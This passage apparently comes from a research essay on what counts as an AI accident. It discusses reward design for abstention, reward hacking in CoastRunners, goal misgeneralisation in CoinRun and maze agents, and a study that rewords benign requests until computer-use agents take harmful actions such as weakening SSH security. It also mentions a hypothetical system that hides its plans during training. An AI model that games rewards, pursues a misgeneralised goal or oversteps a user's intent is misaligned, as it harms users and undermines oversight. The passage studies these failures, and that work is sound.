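The obvious fix is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error, but this can teach the model to decline every question. In a common training method, the model attempts each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose that six of eight attempts are wrong and two decline. Under right-or-wrong rewards, all eight score 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, the average is −0.75, and training strengthens the two that declined. Such groups are common early in training,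 so the model may start to decline everything before it has found the answers it could have given. Every attempt then scores 0, none beats the average, and learning stops. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap" and avoids it by training in two stages, in which the model first explores what it can answer and then learns when to decline.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead varies the reward for declining. It estimates beforehand how likely the model is to answer each question correctly, sets a base reward from that estimate, and subtracts a penalty that changes during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So developers can shift the balance between wrong answers and refusals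 by changing the reward, though fixed reward values won't always produce the balance they want.

### Judging the outcome or the choice

Suppose developers train a model with right-or-wrong rewards, and it makes a guess that has a 30% chance of being right and gets the answer wrong. It scores 0, the same as it would for saying "I don't know". If d, the loss definition's cutoff for a bad score, is above zero, both replies are accidents, including the honest admission of ignorance. If d is zero or lower, neither is, so no cutoff makes only the false answer an accident.

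One could judge the choice instead, by asking whether another available reply would have scored better on average, given how likely the model was to be right. By that standard the wrong guess was no mistake, because guessing was worth 0.3 and declining 0. With a 3-point penalty it becomes one. The penalty also exposes cases in which the two ways of judging disagree:

| Chance of being right | Average value of answering | What happened | Score | Judged by outcome | Judged by choice |
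|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −1.8 | Right | 1 | Good | Bad |
| 30% | −1.8 | Wrong | −3 | Bad | Bad |
| 90% | 0.6 | Right | 1 | Good | Good |
| 90% | 0.6 | Wrong | −3 | Bad | Good |

A model that guesses correctly with only a 30% chance of being right was lucky to avoid a mistake, and a score based on outcomes can't detect that. When an answer with a 90% chance of being right turns out wrong, the model made a sensible decision and had bad luck, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by an accident.

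Hubinger's wording suggests judging a guess by its outcome, since his example of an accidental failure is one where the model "got a very low reward for making the mistake". This is easier than judging the choice to guess, which also requires a probability that the guess is right, and someone has to decide whether to use the model's own confidence or its measured success rate on similar questions. But judging the choice is closer to how training shapes behaviour. Although a single wrong guess gets no reward, guessing gets more reward than declining to answer over thousands of questions, so training strengthens the habit of guessing.

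### How low, and by which score

A fixed cutoff such as zero can't settle whether a wrong answer is an accident. Kalai and colleagues point out that a penalty of 3 for errors creates the same incentives as a rule with no negative scores, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining and 0 for an error. Declining is still better under this second rule, since the 30% guess is worth only 0.3. But the wrong answer now scores 0 instead of −3, so a cutoff at zero would make it an accident under one rule but not the other, even though a sensible model would behave identically under both.

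A cutoff that moves with the scale avoids this. For questions like these, the natural cutoff is the score for "I don't know", so a false answer is an accident if it scores lower than that. A false answer is then an accident under both versions of the 3-point rule. Under right-or-wrong grading, even an identically worded answer is not an accident, because it scores the same as "I don't know".

Choosing which score to use is harder, because a language model is scored in different ways at different stages. The pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, not whether the sentences it produces are true. Computing −ln p(x) for the false date would only measure the probability the model assigned to it. A 2024 theoretical framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, one of his co-authors on the later papers, shows how far this can be from truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that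 a fact in that framework is any statement that can occur in the source of the training text. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, and an error in Wikipedia would not.

The post-training reward is the best candidate because it scores the model's answers. It may penalise the false date heavily or not at all, depending on the developer. The benchmark score usually comes later and isn't strictly part of training, so it shouldn't count under the loss definition. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimise for it throughout, when they choose data, designs and learning methods. If that selection counts as part of training, the base objective includes right-or-wrong benchmarks, which reward guessing.

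Under the engineer's definition, the false date is an accident regardless of the score it received, because OpenAI's engineers did not intend it. The company's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one.

The birthday errors can occur even in familiar situations. The proof assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as those in training, so the model can fail on an ordinary question whose answer wasn't in its training data. Kalai and colleagues list questions unlike the training data as another source of error.

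### Harm that the objective rewards

An objective that scores a false answer no worse than no answer is only mildly faulty. An objective can also reward the unwanted behaviour more than the wanted one. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and not for progress round the course. The engineers assumed the points would reflect the aim of finishing.

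The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. As DeepMind (2020) noted, the points had made going in circles the *optimal* policy, so more or better training would only have made the agent circle more efficiently.

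The burning boat is an accident by the engineer's definition, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, accordingly marks the case as "unintentional". It isn't an accident under the loss definition, because the agent outscores human players. If they average 1,000 points, the agent averages 1,200, so it passes any cutoff that a typical human run passes. With a cutoff of 1,100, the loss definition would even reverse the engineers' judgement and count a boat that sailed the course properly and scored 1,000 as the accident.

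Someone who uses the loss definition can still consider the lagoon harmful. Hubinger would treat it as a problem of *outer alignment*, which means choosing a base objective that matches what people want. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had put wrong objectives first in their list of causes of accidents. Both treat this failure as a safety problem, but only Amodei and colleagues' scheme counts it as an accident.

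The difference matters when engineers look for failures. If OpenAI's team had searched its training records for episodes with unusually low rewards, it would not have found the circling boat. The team had to watch the boat play, or at least check whether it ever finished a race. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have stopped the circling. If the reward had included that feedback, the same circling could have scored badly, and it would then have been an accident under the loss definition too.

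## An agent that learns the wrong goal

The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because its engineers had rewarded the wrong thing, but an agent can also fail when the reward is right. Hubinger described such a case in September 2019, a few months before his exchange with Shah. He proposed training an agent to reach the end of small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit, and then putting it in larger mazes where the arrow is somewhere else.

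He said the agent might fail to cope with a larger maze and get lost, walk to the exit as intended, or walk skilfully to the arrow. If it gets lost, *capability generalisation* has failed, because the agent has not stayed competent in a situation unlike its training. If it walks to the arrow, its capabilities have generalised but *objective generalisation* has failed, because it no longer pursues the intended goal. Hubinger later used the maze to illustrate his worry about exploration, since the agent would not try both the arrow and the exit to find out which was right.

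### Getting lost or going to the wrong place

Suppose the agent gets 10 points for reaching the exit within 200 steps and nothing otherwise. The agent that gets lost and the agent that walks to the arrow both score 0.

| Definition | The agent gets lost | The agent walks to the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's definition | Accident, because nobody intended it | Accident, because nobody intended it |
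| Model's definition | Accident, if the agent has a goal and fails to reach it | Not an accident, if the arrow is the agent's goal |
| Loss definition | Accident, with a score of 0 | Accident, with a score of 0 |
| Generalisation view | Failure to generalise | Failure to generalise |

Only the model's definition separates the two cases, and it requires the agent to have a goal. Hubinger believed his experiment would need a network that could search internally for ways to reach an objective. Shah disagreed, because he thought a network could learn rules of thumb that involve no search and still cope well in new situations, and that people could infer a goal from its behaviour. An inferred goal is enough to describe the failure, but it is weak evidence that the agent intended anything.

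The two failures differ in how much harm they can do. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) suggested splitting a system's robustness into two quantities, one for its capabilities and one for its alignment with the intended objective. He developed the idea with Hubinger and two other researchers. On this view, more robustness isn't always better, because a system that becomes totally confused in a new situation may be preferable to one that still competently pursues the wrong objective.

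For example, suppose the arrow is now in a room where an agent loses 20 points for entering. A lost agent wanders in 5% of the time, so it loses 1 point on average. A skilled agent that seeks the arrow gets there 95% of the time and loses an average of 19. Training that improved only an agent's navigation would therefore make the result worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes the same argument about agents that plan with an internal model of their surroundings. A more accurate model makes these agents better at reaching their goals, including wrong ones.

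*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit marked locations in the right order. During training, a partner bot sometimes showed it the order. Following the partner earned rewards, so the agent learned to do that. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the locations in the worst possible order. The agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving at random, even though its inputs included the rewards and penalties it had just received.

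### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate the arrow-seeking kind of failure in neural networks trained by reward. Hubinger and Shah advised them, and Shah suggested the name *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still handled obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the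 coin and ran to the end of the level.

The failure became much rarer when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. To see why so few levels can matter, suppose that an agent that simply runs right never dies and misses half of the randomly placed coins. If every coin is at the end of its level, this agent averages 10 points, the same as an agent that seeks coins, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. With random coins in 2% of levels, it averages 9.9 while the coin-seeking agent still averages 10, and training can act on that small difference.

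The researchers also investigated what goal the agent had learned. Its network had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate rose towards the end of a level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The actor's behaviour fitted the goal "move right", while the critic's estimates fitted "reach the wall".

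This makes the model's definition hard to apply. Running through the wall was a mistake by the agent's own standard if its goal is whatever the critic rates highly, but not if its goal is to move right. Langosco and colleagues note that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, so the agent may not have the kind of goal that Hubinger's definition requires.

The engineer's definition raises a different problem here, because the researchers moved the coins hoping to produce the failure. Strictly speaking, the missed coins in their tests were therefore not accidents. If a games company had released the same agent and only then discovered the problem, the misses would have been accidents. The behaviour of the agent that followed its partner is closer to an ordinary accident, since DeepMind (2022) said its researchers had not designed it.

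In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, with two chests for each key, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were two keys for each chest, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in the corner of the screen. The goal of collecting keys did not match the reward perfectly even in training.

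### Telling the two failures apart

Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure his two axes. Langosco and colleagues proposed one, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be heading for some goal, or it may be following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. If the goal explanation makes the path more probable but the agent earns little reward, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

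They tried this in a small grid. When an agent's path led to the goal's old location, the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the agent was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved at random everywhere else, the probability was 6.7%. Both agents would have counted as failures under the loss definition. The method is impractical for larger environments because the calculation quickly becomes too big and researchers have to assign a prior probability to every goal the agent might have.

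*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simpler check. The researchers scored each agent on both the true goal and a suspected wrong goal, including on levels where the two goals coincide. If an agent does well on those levels, but earns little true reward and scores highly on the wrong goal where the goals differ, it has kept its capabilities. In a version of the key game with at most three chests within reach, an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for no purpose. This check is practical, but it requires guessing the wrong goal beforehand.

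Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, mapped agents' preferences without starting from a single guess. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects of a given shape and colour, such as a red cross, then trained most of the agents again with another object. They tested every agent on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes for each pair.

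Nothing in the training reward determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so the choices could have been erratic. Brown and Young tested whether one score per object could predict them, using this formula:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose each object over the next 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

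Engineers could use these scores in place of the mesa-objective when they want to apply the model's definition but can't find a goal inside the network. However, they would have to measure the scores for each agent. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the reverse with an agent they trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time.

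Language models can fail in the same way. *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a follow-up to the work of Shah, Varma and colleagues, describes how the language model Gopher asked redundant questions when evaluating mathematical expressions. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case closer to CoinRun. In its biased training set, option A is the correct answer to every multiple-choice question. The labels are all correct, as the rewards in CoinRun were, but the model learns to go by the answer's position.

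### Plaut's research agenda

An engineer may be able to notice that an agent's situation has changed without knowing whether the agent is lost or has the wrong goal. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has built a research programme on this idea. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, he argues that many safety failures are cases of misgeneralisation. Developers presumably saw a system behave well in training, or they would not have deployed it. If it behaves badly afterwards, the cause is probably some difference between training and deployment.

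Plaut's examples include a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, partly because it could not identify someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and networks that detected pneumonia less reliably in X-rays from hospitals not included in their training data. He extends the argument to deception, saying that an AI system that behaves well only under supervision has failed to carry that behaviour over to unsupervised situations. He prefers to describe this in terms of behaviour because nobody can observe a system's true goal directly, and the system may not have a coherent one. But he still thinks it matters whether a system tried to be safe and failed or never tried.

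Plaut doubts that training can prevent such failures altogether. If a coffee-making robot has practised only on uncluttered counters, its training data give it no way to tell whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Engineers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything the robot may encounter. Plaut therefore wants agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask a person for help or do something safe.

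CoinRun is a hard test of the first step. In experiments by Plaut and his colleagues, an agent could hand over control to a mentor that would go for the coin. The researchers compared ways of deciding when to ask for help by how much reward the agent earned for a given amount of help. Ensemble and SVDD, two established techniques for detecting unfamiliar inputs, did no better than asking at random. Plaut suspects that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than those techniques normally have to detect.

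Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when it assigned a low probability to its own preferred move. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every time step, so the longer a level went on, the more likely it was to have asked. The second works because running past the coin does no harm in CoinRun, and late help is still useful. If reaching the wrong goal killed the character, an agent using this method would often ask too late.

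In earlier experiments, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues found that methods based on the agent's internal state asked for help only after mistakes had happened (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all, which would leave the agent little chance of detecting that the coin was out of place.

Results with language models are more encouraging. Plaut and his colleagues tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks that involved using software tools, and another model rated their safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Precise instructions about when to abandon a task raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. But the experiment did not test a prompt that only told the models to be safe, so the improvement may not have come from the option to quit.

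### Accidents without a new situation

If the training score penalises the exploring robot's hundred collisions, they are accidents under the loss definition, even though they involved no new situation. Hubinger's claim that this definition would turn safe exploration into the problem of generalisation therefore doesn't hold for them.

A trained agent may also have learned its training task imperfectly. According to Plaut, a CoinRun agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. Suppose it then plays 1,000 levels, 900 of the familiar kind and 100 with the coin somewhere else. It will fail in about 45 of the familiar levels. If it misses the coin in 60 of the others, about 43% of its 105 failures are in familiar levels.

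Rare events are harder to classify. Suppose one level in a million contains a particular kind of trap. A training set of 100,000 levels then has about a 90% chance of containing no such trap. If the agent later falls into one, it has failed in a situation that was new to it but belonged to the distribution that the training levels came from. Researchers commonly call this a failure to generalise too, but it isn't a failure under *distribution shift*, which is a change in which kinds of situation come up or how often they do. Hubinger didn't specify which of the two he meant. Plaut excludes problems that were already present in training, including those that testers missed because they were rare.

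Safe exploration often depends on generalisation, though the two are different problems. Plaut illustrates this with a choice between two unknown actions, where one gives a reward of 1 for ever and the other a reward of 0 for ever. A learner that can find out only by trying has no safe way to choose. To avoid a mistake it can't undo, it needs information from somewhere else, such as a similar situation it has already met or a person who knows the answer.

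He and his co-authors proved that an agent with both kinds of information can learn safely even where mistakes are irreparable. The agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones. Its total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor and its number of requests both grow more slowly than time. If the requests grew with the square root of time, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in its first million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

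The proof assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Practical systems are far from this, as the failure of standard detectors in CoinRun shows. A second proof, by Sarah Liaw and Plaut, replaces the mentor with a safe fallback action and lets the agent explore only situations fairly similar to those in its training. It also assumes that rewards don't drop sharply as situations become less familiar.

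### Scoring what nobody scored in training

The loss definition also has trouble with accidents that do involve a new situation, because someone has to apply the training score to cases that training didn't cover. This is easy in CoinRun, where the reward code gives 10 points for touching the coin, wherever the coin is.

Now suppose that the engineers of the maze agent can write either of two rules:

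rule 1: 10 points for reaching the exit

rule 2: 10 points for reaching the green arrow

In the small mazes, the exit and the arrow are always in the same place, so the two rules give identical rewards and, if everything else is the same, produce identical agents. In the larger maze, that agent walks to the arrow and scores 0 under rule 1 but 10 under rule 2. Whether this is an accident under the loss definition therefore depends on which rule is in the code, even though the choice made no difference to the agent. One reader of Hubinger's proposal was unsure whether the agent in the large maze was supposed to find the arrow or the exit.

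Better labels don't necessarily remove the ambiguity. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent trained with labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, and they differ only in cases where the engineer would be wrong.

When the reward comes from people's judgements, even the rule for giving it may be unclear. Shah later set a quiz about an AI system that proposes changes to software and gets a reward for each one that programmers check and accept. The programmers judge every change correctly during training. After deployment, the system sets up farms where it forces people to spend all day accepting useless changes. The training objective could have been to write changes that implement the requested feature or to get programmers to accept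 changes, since both fit every reward the system received. The farms score badly on the first objective but extremely well on the second.

Shah gave the quiz to more than ten full-time alignment researchers, along with a second version in which the system had noticed that it was in training and was writing useful changes only to hide its plans. A majority called the first case *outer misalignment*, a fault in the training objective. Almost everyone called the second *inner misalignment*, where the trained system's objective differs from the one used in training. These answers are inconsistent, because the second case is just the first with more information.

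He concluded that researchers should stop trying to sort every failure into one of these categories, although he thought some cases were clear, such as CoastRunners (a faulty specification) and CoinRun (goal misgeneralisation). For people who still want to sort failures, one option he considered is to ask whether the feedback on the actual training data was good. This avoids guessing what reward people would have given in situations that never came up. The programmers accepted only useful changes, so in that sense their feedback was good and both of their cases are failures of generalisation. If good feedback must also reward doing the right thing for the right reasons, their feedback was bad in the second case.

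A commenter objected that engineers can often find out what reward they would have given, by running the reward function or asking the people who gave the ratings. But he thought the answer was irrelevant to classifying the failure, because a reward the system never received can't have influenced it. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Richard Ngo likewise looks for the causes of bad behaviour in the training rewards and in how the policy generalises from them.

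This is a good reason not to use the loss definition to explain failures. It is a weaker reason not to use it to judge outcomes, since a standard can be useful even if it didn't influence the behaviour it measures. But the engineers need to choose the standard before they see the result. Otherwise, they can pick whichever of rule 1 and rule 2 gives the verdict they like.

### Generalisation as a research target

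The generalisation view lets researchers study mistakes without first establishing what a system wants. They can change a situation, measure how the system's behaviour changes, and test whether the system can recognise that the situation is unfamiliar. These experiments work even for a network with no goal of its own, to which the model's definition can't be applied. They also suggest remedies that the engineer's definition doesn't, such as using a more varied training set or having the system ask for help.

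However, the view puts getting lost and walking to the arrow in the same category, and the two need different remedies. If the agent gets lost, its engineers can add larger mazes to the training set. If it walks to the arrow, larger mazes will only make it better at finding arrows, unless some of them have the arrow and the exit in different places. Langosco and colleagues point out that the great variety among CoinRun's 100,000 levels did not prevent the failure. The agent needed levels that separated running right from getting the coin, and someone had to realise that it might confuse the two before they could provide those levels.

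## A computer-use agent that changes the wrong settings

A *computer-use agent* is a language model that operates an ordinary computer for someone by reading the screen, clicking, typing and running commands. It receives its task in words, whereas the agents in mazes and video games learned their goals from rewards. People rarely list everything the agent should leave alone, so it can carry out a request competently and still do something the user would have forbidden.

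*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to create an account with limited access for logging in through SSH, a standard program for remote access. The agent edited the SSH settings and switched on password login for the whole machine. A password is a weaker safeguard than the cryptographic key that SSH can require instead, so the agent made the entire computer easier to attack while setting up one restricted account.

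The user didn't want this change, so it is an accident under the engineer's definition, which covers the people who run a system as well as those who build it. The model's definition is harder to apply. The agent changed the setting deliberately, apparently because it had misread the request, so it's unclear whether it made a mistake by the standard of its own goals.

### Four criteria for an unintended behaviour

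Jones and colleagues call this kind of harm an *unintended behaviour* and set four criteria for it:

1. The agent departs from what the user intended. Users don't write complete specifications, so a person or an automated evaluator has to infer the intention from the request, its context and normal security practice.
2. The request and the contents of the computer are both benign. This excludes users who ask for something harmful and web pages that contain an attacker's hidden instructions.
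3. The action is unsafe, and not merely irrelevant to the task. The study concentrates on harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data and systems.
4. The behaviour is distinct from a general mistake. The agent has to make a coordinated effort towards the harmful outcome.

In a general mistake, the agent understands the user correctly but carries out the task incorrectly. For example, it knows the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. Jones and colleagues expect more capable agents to stop making such errors, and they wanted to study problems that greater capability wouldn't remove.

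So "unintended" means only unintended by the user, and the agent's behaviour has to be deliberate. The fourth criterion therefore excludes the clearest accidents under the model's definition, such as the wrong click, and includes the harm that came from a plan.

To tell accidental changes from deliberate ones, the researchers rely on the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. They treat a written plan to change the machine-wide settings as evidence that the agent did it on purpose.

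### How the researchers found the harm

The tasks came from OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer work. For each task, a language model proposed a plausible harm and a small rewording of the request that would make the harm more likely without asking for it. Other models rejected rewordings that were unrealistic or suggested the harm too directly. This left 361 reworded requests, based on 66 original tasks.

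AutoElicit, the researchers' program, then gave a reworded request to an agent and had other models summarise and judge what the agent did. If the agent had done no harm, the program used the result to reword the request again, for up to ten rounds. The table shows the share of starting requests that eventually led to harm when GPT-5 did the rewording. "System tasks" use basic tools such as the terminal and file manager, and "multi-application tasks" combine programs such as an email client and an office suite.

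| Agent | System tasks | Multi-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% of 109 requests | 60.8% of 194 requests |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 requests | 67.8% of 171 requests |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% of 60 requests | 86.7% of 60 requests |

For Haiku and Operator, the researchers kept only tasks in which five runs of the original request had caused no harm. They did not filter the smaller Opus sample in this way, so its higher figures don't show that Opus is more dangerous.

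These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use, because the program was searching for failures. If each version of a request had an independent 12% chance of causing harm, trying ten versions would cause harm at least once about 72% of the time. In the experiments, 69% to 86% of the program's successes needed at least one further round of rewording. About one in ten of Haiku's requests ended in harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical.

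The evaluator also made errors. Three researchers checked a sample of the cases it had flagged as harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them. It was right about 49 of 50 cases it considered harmless. If 79.5% of all Haiku's flagged cases were harmful, Haiku's figures would fall to roughly 58% and 48%. That is still good evidence that ordinary-looking requests can lead to serious harm and that such requests are not especially difficult to find. Vague requests to clean something up repeatedly led the agent to delete too much.

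### Intending an outcome and endorsing it

The two halves of the model's definition can be applied separately, as an *intention test* of what the agent was aiming at beforehand and an *endorsement test* of how well the result fits its goals afterwards. Both tests have the same result for the wrong click on Delete, because the agent didn't intend to lose the file and the loss serves none of its goals.

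Whether the SSH agent made an accidental mistake depends on its goal. Suppose its goal is to do what the user wants, and it mistakenly thinks the user wants password login across the machine. It intends the change, so the change is not an accident under the intention test. But once the agent learns what the user meant, the result is bad by its own standard, which makes the change an accident under the endorsement test.

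Now suppose the agent's goal is only to complete the request as it first understood it. The result still meets that goal after the user complains, and it is not an accident under either test. Both agents could write the same plan and type the same commands.

A slip can also produce the result the agent wanted. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis gets so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. The death is an accident by the intention test, because Louis did not intend to hit anyone on the road, but not by the endorsement test, because he wanted his uncle dead.

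### Formal accounts of intention

To apply the intention test, we need a way to decide which outcomes an agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations for how some of them affect others. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and gives each complete outcome a *utility*, a number for how good that outcome is. The agent intends an *action* if it performs that action, could have done something else, and expects at least as much utility from it as from any alternative. Given what he believed, Louis would have preferred to stay on the road, so he did not intend to run over the pedestrian.

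Intending an *outcome* is a separate matter, since an action can have many effects that the agent doesn't care about. Here they ask whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome had been settled already. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a closely related test. In simplified form, an agent intended an outcome if this holds for some alternative action:

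expected utility of the chosen action ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as the chosen action would have left it

Suppose a computer-use agent gains 10 points for freeing up disk space and loses 3 if the user has to log in to every website again. Clearing the browser's stored data has both effects and is worth 10 − 3 = 7. Doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent clears the data.

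- If the free space were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 10. Since 7 ≤ 10, the agent intended to free up space.
- If the lost logins were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth −3. Since 7 is greater than −3, the agent did not intend the user to lose the logins.

The agent knew that the logins would be lost. Their loss is still an accident under the intention test, because the agent didn't intend it. It isn't an accident under the endorsement test, because a total of 7 is a good result by the agent's goals. Ward and colleagues likewise conclude that a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy a neighbour's car, does not intend to destroy the car.

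They call this standard *direct intent*, and contrast it with *indirect intent*, which also covers side effects that the agent was almost certain would follow. Someone who blows up an aeroplane to collect insurance on it indirectly intends the deaths of the passengers. For judging AI accidents, indirect intent is closer to ordinary usage, because few people would call a harm an accident if the agent foresaw it and went ahead anyway.

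An agent may also have several reasons for acting, none of them sufficient alone. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who gives to charity to help, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. If any one of these were guaranteed, she would still donate for the other two, so testing them one at a time would suggest that she intended none of them. Under both accounts, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that, if all were guaranteed, would remove her reason to donate. That set excludes the newsletter the charity also sends her.

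The two accounts differ on whether an agent can intend an outcome that depends on luck. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent intends an outcome only if it is the best result the agent considers possible for the variables it is trying to affect. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a video service that tries to maximise viewing time. The service gets its best result when a user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the service intends this, and that it doesn't intend the viewing it causes by choosing addictive videos. Ward and colleagues count only outcomes that the agent believes its choice affects.

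Both accounts also depend on how finely someone describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a runaway trolley that will stop only if it hits a person on a side track. If a model of this case has separate variables for hitting the person and the death, whoever diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, they intend the death as well.

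The same problem arises with SSH. Suppose the agent wanted only to let the new account log in with a password. If the causal model has one variable for password login on the whole machine, the agent intended the machine-wide change. If it has one variable for the new account and another for all the other accounts, exposing those accounts to password login was a side effect. To choose between these models, an engineer would have to know whether the agent recognised that it could have changed the setting for the new account alone.

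### Agents without coherent goals

The formal accounts keep Hubinger's condition that the model must have coherent goals, and make it more precise. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility, so it must have a consistent ranking of outcomes.

The *behavioural* version of Ward and colleagues' test is meant to work without knowing the agent's utilities. An observer fixes an outcome in the environment, and if the agent then changes what it does, it intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues applied this test to the CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the end of each level. When Langosco and colleagues put a coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end, so getting the coin can't have been a sufficient reason for going there.

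But many systems change what they do when their surroundings change, so by this test alone, even a thermostat that stops heating a warm room would count as intending to warm it. Ward and colleagues proved that the behavioural test agrees with the test based on the agent's beliefs and utilities if the agent responds optimally to every such change and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 comes close enough for the behavioural test to be useful, but acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models meet the condition.

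The computer-use experiments give some reason to doubt that the agent has a stable goal. Haiku completed the original tasks without harm in five runs, then caused harm after modest changes to the wording. The new wording could have misled an agent with a stable goal about what the user wanted, or the agent could have had no stable goal and each wording triggered a different habit. It makes sense to ask whether the agent would endorse the result only if it has a stable goal.

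### Hubinger's capabilities argument

Even if an agent does have coherent goals, Hubinger denied that preventing accidents under the model's definition is really a safety problem. A model that fails less often by its own standard is better at achieving its goals. Making models better at this, including in unfamiliar situations, is the problem of capability generalisation. He argued that developers have every reason to work on that problem anyway, to the extent that one can reasonably say so of any machine-learning problem.

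The argument fits the mistaken click on Delete well. An agent that reads the screen more accurately will make fewer such errors, whatever its goals are. But greater skill makes an agent more dangerous if its goal is harmful, as with the maze agent that sought the arrow.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment somewhat differently. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, he defined alignment as the property "that your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". When he proposed this definition in 2018, he gave the example of an assistant that thinks you like apples and goes to buy some, although you prefer oranges. The assistant is aligned but has made a mistake. Learning more about you would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

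Christiano judges the agent's goal by what the user wants. In his argument, Hubinger takes the goal as given, whether it is good or bad. They would agree about the wrong click. If an SSH agent wanted to help but misread the request, they would probably both attribute the mistake to a lack of competence.

Jones and colleagues disagree and describe the SSH change as a failure of goal alignment, because the agent worked deliberately towards something the user did not want. They count it as a safety problem when an agent misunderstands the user, and as a general mistake when it understands the request but fails to carry it out. Christiano counts both as failures of competence if the agent was trying to help.

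### Measuring what greater capability fixes

If Hubinger is right about a type of mistake, more capable models should make it less often without any special safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues developed a way to check such claims in *Safetywashing* (2024), which Jones and colleagues cite as a reason for excluding general mistakes.

Ren and colleagues combined 12 capability benchmarks into a single score for each of 26 chat models. They compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

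| Safety benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
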